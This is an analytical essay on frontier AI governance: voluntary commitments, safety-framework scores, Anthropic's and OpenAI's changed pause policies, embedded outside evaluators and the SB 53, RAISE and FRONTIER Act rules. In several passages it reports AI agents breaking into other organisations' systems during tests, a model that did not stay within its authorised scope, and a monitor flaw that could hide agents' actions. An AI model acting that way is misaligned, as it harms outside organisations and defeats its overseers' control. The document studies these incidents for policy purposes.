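In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Four were to test models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, protect model weights (the internal parameters needed to copy a model), and reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four covered watermarks, public reporting, research on social risks, and the use of AI against problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

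Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point when its own published documents showed the answer was yes. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent and Apple lowest with 13 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 per cent, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

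These results are out of date, since the evidence ends in December 2024, and the zeros are hard to interpret. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public proof, but the company may still have acted. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and companies have a good reason not to describe how they protect model weights from theft. Some of the companies that scored zero on weight security barely develop models, and Apple had signed only five months before the evidence ended.

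The commitments were also loosely worded. For the first seven signatories, they covered only models more powerful than any then available, and for the next eight, they covered only models more powerful than the company's own best. A signatory that built no such model arguably had no obligations under them.

A high score is also ambiguous, because a company can earn points for things it would have done without promising to. OpenAI's (2025) account of its commitments listed its preparedness, alignment and platform safety teams and an internal Safety Advisory Group. A reader could confirm that these teams existed, but not whether they had ever changed a decision. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as proof and suggest that companies report after six months on what they did for each promise.

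The commitments that companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 were more specific. Sixteen companies, later joined by others, each agreed to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to state which risks it would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Outsiders can easily check whether a framework exists. To assess the quality of the frameworks, SaferAI, a non-profit that rates risk management, scored twelve of them in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria based on practice in older hazardous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 52 per cent, so developers could have improved considerably by copying one another. SaferAI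 scored only the written policies, not whether companies followed them.

The most recent grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the overall grade averages the six areas. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for two of the areas. "Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling models that match or exceed human abilities.

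| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

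Four of the eight companies with an earlier grade received a lower one this time, and one received a higher one. Small changes in grades may mean little, because the panel had gained a member and the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military work.

A low grade also doesn't show that a company broke a promise, because the reviewers judged companies by what they considered adequate, regardless of what each had promised. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed commitments that *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes as pledges to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack without publishing the results. This lowers its score in the index, but it may still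 have kept its commitments. Chinese rules already require a security assessment before many public-facing models can launch, so even proof of testing wouldn't show that the voluntary pledge had made a difference.

Z.ai and Mistral are in a weaker position because both signed the Seoul commitments (Z.ai under its earlier name, Zhipu). Sixteen months after the deadline for publishing a safety framework, the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai had not published one and urged Mistral to publish a full one. Mistral told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the institute's index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add whatever controls they need. That may explain some of Mistral's low marks, but it does not excuse the company from publishing the framework it promised.

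Axios also points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Reviewers with other views might have given higher grades, but they would have faced the same lack of evidence, because the institute could not verify what companies reported and had to assume that official accounts were true. Five of the nine companies answered its survey, but nobody could check their answers.

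### The promise to stop

Publishing a safety document is easier than stopping work on a valuable model. Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once contained the best-known promise to stop. Under version 2.2, of May 2025, the company would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. Under the one exception, in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

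Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An exception that had covered reckless rivals thus became part of the main rule. In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of its planned safety work and regular Risk Reports on its models. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with committing to third-party audits and still ranks its framework above all the others.

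When Anthropic announced the new version, it attributed the change partly to politics, saying that governments had been slow to act on AI safety and that Washington had turned its attention to competitiveness. It also said that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop if competitors were "blazing ahead".

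This is a serious argument. In the race that Han and colleagues modelled, a careful team with a careless rival wins nothing, and the careless team still builds its system. If the careful company also does the best safety research, its withdrawal from the race might leave everyone worse off.

The index's reviewers were not persuaded. They described the retreat from pause pledges as a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and they want Anthropic to reverse it. A promise to pause matters most when the race is close, which is when the new policy lets the company continue. Close races are also normal. In his November 2026 newsletter *AI #195*, Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's newest model matched Anthropic's on one broad capability index and trailed it slightly on another. Neither company had an obvious lead that would have triggered a pause.

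The new version is also hard to reconcile with the commitment Anthropic signed in Seoul not to develop a model with intolerable risks, which had no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic could answer that each company sets its own thresholds, and that what is tolerable depends on what others are doing. But if a company can change its threshold whenever a rival changes course, outsiders can hardly ever show that the company has crossed it.

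OpenAI had introduced a similar clause in April 2025, which allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 framework that its safeguards would protect society effectively only if other developers adopted similar ones, and that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. The Future of Life Institute lists both companies, along with Meta and Anthropic, among those that have weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally.

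Such clauses are dangerous because they can reinforce one another. If one company relaxes a safeguard because a rival might, the rival can then cite that decision to justify relaxing its own. OpenAI's duty to announce an adjustment offers some protection, since governments and customers would at least learn about it.

By the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI were both endorsing the option of a pause, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support one. According to the institute, all this support was conditional on well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopping together under terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to pause first. The proposals also did not specify what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

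Anthropic rewrote its policy two months after the president's order against state AI laws, which fits the theory that voluntary standards weaken when the threat of law fades. But the rewrite may also have been a response to California's SB 53, which had made published frameworks enforceable in January and so gave companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI organises the commitments in its *Frontier Governance Framework* around Californian and European law and expects to revise them as legal requirements change. No public evidence shows that legal risk drove Anthropic's rewrite, and the company's stated reasons are enough to explain it.

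### The pauses of August and September 2026

The best evidence for voluntary restraint came in August, six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge. Although no statute required it, OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted valuable work after their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Several of the pauses were in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and being rewarded for success. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (both 2026) describe most of the measures, and Reuters and the Associated Press reported the rest.

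Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must not deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

| What the company did | Whether a published rule required it |
|---|---|
| On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on its Astra model that did not meet stronger controls | Largely yes. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capability |
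| In August, OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until the 28th | Only in general terms. OpenAI chose the scope and length itself |
| By 31 August, Anthropic had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Apparently not. It had given up its general promise to pause in February |
| By 25 September, OpenAI had paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Only in general terms. It would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards |
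| In late September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Apparently not. The reported fault was that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

High and Critical are levels of capability, such as skill at cyberattacks, but the reported fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release was shelved, concerned its willingness to stay within limits. A company that held back only models that crossed its written thresholds might have released it. This supports leaving companies discretion to stop a release, because no framework's drafters can foresee every way in which a model may be unsafe.

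Discretion also has drawbacks. Outsiders could not tell in advance what would make OpenAI stop, and they had no agreed test for whether it was right to start again. According to Mowshowitz, the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, about seven weeks after news of the shelving. OpenAI may have corrected the fault in that time. But with a fixed rule, there would have been a limit, set in advance, on how often a model could exceed its authority and still be fit for release, and readers could have compared the new model's results with that limit.

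The framework also lets OpenAI's leaders approve or reject the safeguards that its Safety Advisory Group recommends. A committee of the board oversees their decisions. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the group.

OpenAI may not have been entirely free to make its own safety decisions. When the company restructured, state attorneys general obtained commitments about who would control those decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors the restructuring, argues that the commitments cover how quickly OpenAI resumes training after an incident, and that its non-profit parent is accountable for such decisions. The group sees early signs that the parent is not exercising enough oversight. If the group is right about what the commitments cover, a public official could at least question a decision to resume training.

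All these pauses were also a response to something that had already gone wrong, whereas the Seoul commitments and the early Responsible Scaling Policy were meant to stop a developer before its model did damage. Pausing after a break-in is still valuable, and both companies gave up time in a close race to do it. But a pause after the fact would be much less useful if the first serious failure were a catastrophe.

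### Outside evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same. The main weakness of the scoring studies is that researchers can see only what a company chooses to publish. Such access would address that weakness if companies provide it.

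METR and Redwood Research, both non-profits, had already taken part in a small trial at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden agents' actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had corrected those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public got a broad summary.

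The conditions have improved since then. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, partly because they feared losing trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The table compares the trial with two later arrangements.

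| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 2026, after the trial | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Staff | Two, for three weeks | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
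| Redactions | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions independently | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential material, and Apollo may explain how this affects its conclusions |

Anthropic has come closest to keeping its September pledge, but so far only with METR. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR will publish the results of its assessments, and that the company is also working with Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. The latter two partnerships are more limited. CNA reports that SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of one risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

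OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to judge how well the company's own tests detect deception and manipulation. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the organisation's right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the deal.

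As a condition of its work, Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This may prevent a careless remark from becoming a finding, but it also gives the company some control over what its staff can reveal. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that access to selected material for a few months is not what Altman promised. He notes that OpenAI presented the scheme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of late September, and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. His criticism fairly describes the present terms, but OpenAI calls this a first phase and, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement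 with four firms*, plans further assessments, so it may yet do what Altman said. California sued OpenAI over safety incidents in the same week as the announcement, but Altman had made his pledge two months earlier, so the lawsuit can't have prompted it.

METR's work inside Anthropic uncovered a difference between the company's public and confidential accounts of how much AI was speeding up its research. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found a central estimate just below two in the confidential version. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed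 readers better. The public statement was not false, but it gave a more reassuring impression than the confidential one. None of the scoring studies could have detected this, because their evidence would have included only the public version.

Independence remains a problem because the companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators should have no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A recent takeover target may still be an honest assessor, but a regulator would probably have chosen a different one.

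Even a fully independent evaluator would have limited power. Rost considers voluntary commitments the weakest of the institutional designs he compares. Under the definition of accountability he uses, somebody must be able to see what the company does, make it justify its conduct, and impose consequences if the justification is poor. Embedded evaluators help with the first two, but neither company has given them the power to stop a training run or a release. If METR concluded that one of Anthropic's models was too dangerous to release, it could publish that conclusion, but Anthropic could still release the model.

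## What the binding rules require and what they have changed

The European Commission can overrule a developer, which an outside evaluator such as METR cannot do. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and make them withdraw a model from the EU market. In the United States, California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. These laws give legal force to some promises companies used to make voluntarily, but each developer still writes most of the standard it has to meet.

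### Who decides what is safe enough

Four duties recur across the frontier AI laws, bills and voluntary schemes that CSIS compared. The developer must adopt a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess whether its models have dangerous capabilities, and reduce the risks it finds. The rules differ more in who enforces these duties and how.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
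|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that train a model above 10^26 operations; the main duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue | Those above both 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Providers of general-purpose models; the strictest duties start at 10^25 operations, or when the Commission designates a model |
| What they must publish or test | A public safety framework, and a public report on each new model that summarises its risk assessment | Much the same as in California | Tests for severe risks, plus a framework and a report on each model for the regulator |
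| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who decides what is safe enough | The developer | The developer | The developer, but the Commission can disagree |
| Who checks | The attorney general; outside audits are optional | An office in the Department of Financial Services and the attorney general; outside audits are optional | The Commission's AI Office; signatories of the code also use outside evaluators, with exceptions |
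| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, the Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026 |

Illinois legislators approved a third state law, SB 315, in 2026. According to CSIS, it resembles the other two but requires outside evaluation. New York's bill once contained the same requirement but lost it after fierce opposition, much as California's did. Both states now require developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

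SB 53 requires developers to consider single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It doesn't set an acceptable probability for such a disaster, specify which tests to run, or define what result should stop a release. One company could set its limit for cyber capabilities at breaking into a well-defended network without help, and another at disabling a national power grid. Both would comply if they published their limits and kept to them. A Californian prosecutor can therefore act against a company much more easily for breaking a commitment than for making a weak one.

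New York nearly went further than California. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court could have found a developer's own limit too lax. The final law dropped the ban and follows California's approach.

Developers have less freedom in Europe. The AI Act requires those with the most capable models to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The code adds that signatories must examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also define in advance how much risk they would accept and justify that limit to the AI Office. Companies still propose the limit, but EU officials can reject their reasoning, which no California official has clear authority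 to do.

The European code lets developers keep their safety frameworks confidential, requiring a public summary only where publication would help control the risk. California requires more public disclosure, so researchers and journalists may notice weaknesses that a small regulator misses.

The penalties differ even more. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. Bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit might deter a developer in California more than the fine.

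### When the outside standard does not exist

Legislators can avoid writing technical detail into a law by citing a standard that somebody else maintains. A building code, for example, may cite a particular edition of a fire-safety standard, which then becomes part of the law. None of the frontier AI laws does this, because no standards body has published a test method for catastrophic risk.

SB 53 refers to standards more loosely. A large developer's framework must explain how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The advantage is that a good test method could influence frameworks as soon as it appeared, without a new statute. Until then, the law still works but requires less, because a developer can comply by citing a management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 and describing its own methods.

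The EU gives standards a stronger role, since following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance. No such standard existed for general-purpose models when their developers' duties began, so the AI Act lets developers rely on the code of practice in the meantime. Developers that don't sign the code must show by other adequate means that they comply. Meta declined to sign when the code appeared in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both companies are still subject to the duties.

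Because the code served as a substitute, these duties could start on time, unlike those for high-risk systems. The AI Act also lets the Commission issue its own common rules if it finds a code inadequate. A legislature that wants to rely on outside standards would benefit from copying this arrangement.

### What has changed so far

The laws' clearest effect is on company documents. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI also now has a framework organised around Californian and European law. Having separate documents lets a company keep ambitious goals in the voluntary one and put only what it is sure it can deliver in the compliance one. Readers therefore need to know which document a prosecutor could enforce.

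These companies had published safety frameworks long before any law required them, so SB 53 did not create the practice. Companies also influenced the laws. Anthropic proposed its own transparency rules to legislators while the state bills were under discussion, and CSIS describes the result as a "complex coevolution between governments and companies". Proposals that went well beyond industry practice mostly failed. None of the newer state bills that CSIS examined includes the duty to be able to shut a model down completely, one of the most controversial parts of California's vetoed SB 1047.

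When a law mostly requires what companies already do, it is hard to tell whether they would have continued without it. SB 53's effect should be easier to see in its less familiar duties. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and they may not punish employees who report serious dangers. President Biden's 2023 executive order had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, almost a year before SB 53 took effect.

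It is too early to judge these duties by the number of incidents reported. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports in confidence and does not have to publish anonymised summaries until January 2027. The count may also be low simply because SB 53 makes a loss of control over a model reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent escaped a test and broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the developer might not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer in a way that showed a much higher catastrophic risk.

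The first widely reported allegation of a breach came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as having High cyber capability. The Midas Project said the company's framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied the violation, saying that its framework was ambiguously worded and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods.

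The dispute exposes a weakness of laws that enforce a company's own rules. A company has to guess what a regulator meant by an unclear rule, but here the company wrote the rule and could explain afterwards what it had meant. A court need not accept the explanation, but it would have little precedent for interpreting such a technical document, and the company could rewrite the sentence before the next release. Still, without SB 53 there would have been no legal violation to allege, and any gap between OpenAI's framework and its conduct would have been left to critics to raise, as most broken promises were in earlier years.

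California's attorney general can also use other laws. The state sued OpenAI over safety incidents in November 2026, but the case is too recent to have settled how courts will treat frontier developers. New York's attorney general can't enforce the RAISE Act before January.

The European Commission can begin by requesting documents and information from a developer. If the answers are inadequate, it can test the model itself, and it can fine a company that refuses to answer or supplies misleading information. The AI Act doesn't require the Commission to announce these requests, so the public may not see the early stages of enforcement. Fines would also be a poor measure of the law's effect, since a developer may quietly correct a problem after the first request.

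Illinois's compulsory evaluations should provide a better test of what law adds, because most developers did not routinely let outsiders check their compliance. But Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting independent evaluators in the autumn of 2026, which makes the law's effect harder to isolate. If audits become common, the summer's accidents may be more responsible than the Illinois law. The law's effect would then be easier to see at companies that had never invited an evaluator.

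### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would go further than the state laws. The bill is by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), it had six sponsors, three from each party, when it went to two House committees on 23 July. It divides developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

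| Tier | Who belongs to it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone that has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over the past three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit; register; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
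| Very large | Over the past three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

The online forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* puts roughly five companies in the top tier. Its author had complained that an earlier draft, which based duties on revenue alone, would have imposed none on a rich laboratory that trained frontier models but had no products. The new bill gives such a laboratory duties from the start, but only the lightest ones. A company that had spent $5 billion and earned less than $50 million would still not need a safety framework or an audit, however dangerous its model was.

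A second weakness is that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would review the thresholds at least every two years, could raise them but not lower them. If better algorithms allowed a company to build a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress for a new law. Legislators concerned about red tape probably wanted to stop an agency from regulating small companies, but this restriction leaves the bill open to the problem that o1-mini illustrated in 2024.

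The bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California does. It would count any unauthorised access to a model's weights and any loss of control over a model, even if no one was hurt. The bill also comes closer than any of the state laws to setting a safety standard of its own. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. In the top tier, safeguards would have to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

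That standard may be easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose a model was expected to bring $500 billion in benefits and had a 10 per cent chance of causing a $3 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss would be $300 billion, so the model would pass, even if the developer had refused to spend $1 million on a safeguard that halved the risk. A better rule would also require every safeguard whose benefit clearly exceeded its cost. The definition doesn't include that requirement, though the Under Secretary might be able to add it through the rules for assessments.

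The bill relies on independent verification organisations, which are private assessors licensed by the government, to judge whether a very large developer meets the standard. An applicant for a licence would submit its proposed tests and explain how it would keep them current. Once hired, an assessor would have access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to respond to any recommendations, and the assessor would then have another week to say whether the response was good enough.

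The fines for the top tier, up to $1 million a day for each violation, apply to a company that fails to hire an assessor, withholds records or doesn't respond. The bill lists no fine for a developer that meets these requirements but still leaves the risk too high. The Under Secretary's rules could require corrective action in some circumstances, but the bill doesn't specify which. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, therefore wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early.

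The bill's strongest power is for emergencies. If a model's development, release or internal use presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict it. An assessor that discovered such a risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, renewable only if the Secretary made a new finding. Orders would normally extend to modified copies and to later models trained largely on the original's outputs. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day and, if done wilfully, lead to ten years in prison.

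In return, developers could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in court. No other federal official, including the president, could use another route to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This should reassure companies that fear improvised bans, though a future president might regret it if the procedure proved too slow. The emergency power would also have limited value once a developer had released a model's weights, because it would be hard to reach people who had downloaded them and had no connection to the developer.

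### What would happen to state laws

Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate the use of AI, protect children and decide how their own agencies buy AI systems. It isn't clear from the word "new" whether laws already in force would be spared, but the clause is very likely meant to cover them, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as its targets.

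The June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have displaced state laws for three years, but the July bill would displace them with no time limit. The July clause also has no delayed start, although the federal duty to publish a framework begins a year after enactment. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules, licensed assessments for the top tier would be unlikely to become compulsory until about 18 months after enactment. States might therefore lose their laws long before the federal ones applied. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise supports the bill, asked Congress to keep state laws until the replacements are ready.

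Employees would also lose the whistleblower protections that the June draft included, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. This is slightly too strong, since any member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident. But an employee who noticed that her company was ignoring its framework before any incident would have no such channel and no federal protection against being fired.

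On 19 November 2026, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would replace Section 9(b) with floor preemption. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The full text had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

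Much will depend on that text, because a law can be stricter than the federal minimum in one respect and weaker in another. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". California's 15-day deadline would clearly be weaker than the July bill's 72-hour one, but the state's whistleblower protection would be stronger. If courts compared whole laws, a single weak clause might invalidate the rest of SB 53. Comparing one duty at a time would be fairer to the states but would leave developers with more rules to track.

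Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports the views of three people involved in the dispute as of 1 December. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and the states to keep authority over issues such as children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. Matt Schruers of CCIA said preemption was not a goal in itself and that companies need a harmonised national approach. Alan Butler of EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let ordinary conflict rules settle the remaining disagreements. Schruers and Butler are closer to each other than the public argument suggests. If the federal minimum were as strict as the strictest state law, most of the differences that trouble Schruers would disappear, at least until a state passed something stricter.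 The industry would then have to accept obligations it has resisted for two years.

None of the panellists predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes competing proposals that range from mandatory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence.

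### Whether private assessors can do the job

Few organisations can assess a frontier model, and many of those have only a few dozen staff. A duty to hire one could therefore delay developers while rivals abroad carry on. Small competitors would suffer most if the largest companies booked all the qualified assessors.

The bill partly addresses this concern. Only the top tier needs a licensed assessor, and that duty starts no earlier than a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an assessor able to take on a client. Assessors may hire specialist subcontractors, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether there were enough assessors. A developer would not need a favourable assessment before releasing a model, so a queue for assessors would expose it to fines but would not legally stop the release.

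But these provisions have gaps. Licensing a single assessor would trigger the assessment requirement for all five or so companies in the top tier, even if that assessor had room for only one client. Large developers' yearly audits, which also require frontier safety expertise, would begin a year after enactment whether or not there were enough auditors. If the Under Secretary never licensed anyone, the assessment requirement would never take effect, so an administration that disliked the law could weaken it by licensing assessors slowly. It would be better to set a fixed date and let the government grant short extensions to developers that had tried and failed to find an assessor. The European code similarly excuses signatories that can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search.

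Others object that private audits are too weak because the company chooses and pays its own auditor. Keith reports that Utah legislators are considering the same problem. Under the federal bill, a company and its yearly auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result. A licensed assessor would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, and could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete or the models it approved turned out to be unsafe. Fathom argues that competition between assessors and the threat of losing a licence would let oversight keep pace with the science.

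Competition could also work against safety when there are only about five customers. An assessor with two of them would lose half its main income if one left, and a developer could leave after a critical report. Revoking an assessor's licence after a failure comes too late if the failure is a catastrophe. The bill also protects licensed assessors from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This protection may attract more firms, but it removes much of the financial reason to be careful. Congress could reduce the conflict of interest by having the government assign assessors and collect their fees from developers.

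Schruers said lawmakers must first decide what an audit would measure, and suggested drawing on bodies such as ISO. That is fairly clear for the bill's yearly audit, which compares a company's conduct with its published framework. Licensed assessors have the harder task of deciding whether the safeguards are good enough, and each would propose its own method, so two competent assessors could disagree about the same model. Until there is an accepted test, the Under Secretary would have to judge which methods deserved a licence, and would need staff who understood the tests as well as the assessors did.

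## What happened in 2026 when dangerous capabilities arrived before a standard

In 2026, American developers built models that could break into other organisations' computers. The emergency orders and licensed assessors in the FRONTIER Act were still only proposals, so companies and officials had to rely on existing powers and promises. Their decisions are the closest thing to a test of managing dangerous models without a standard, although a handful of episodes can't show how often that approach would fail.

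### The model that Anthropic withheld

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. In *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, Lee (2026) describes the project as a $100 million coalition. He quotes the head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who said that intruders once needed days to extract an organisation's most valuable data and now need minutes.

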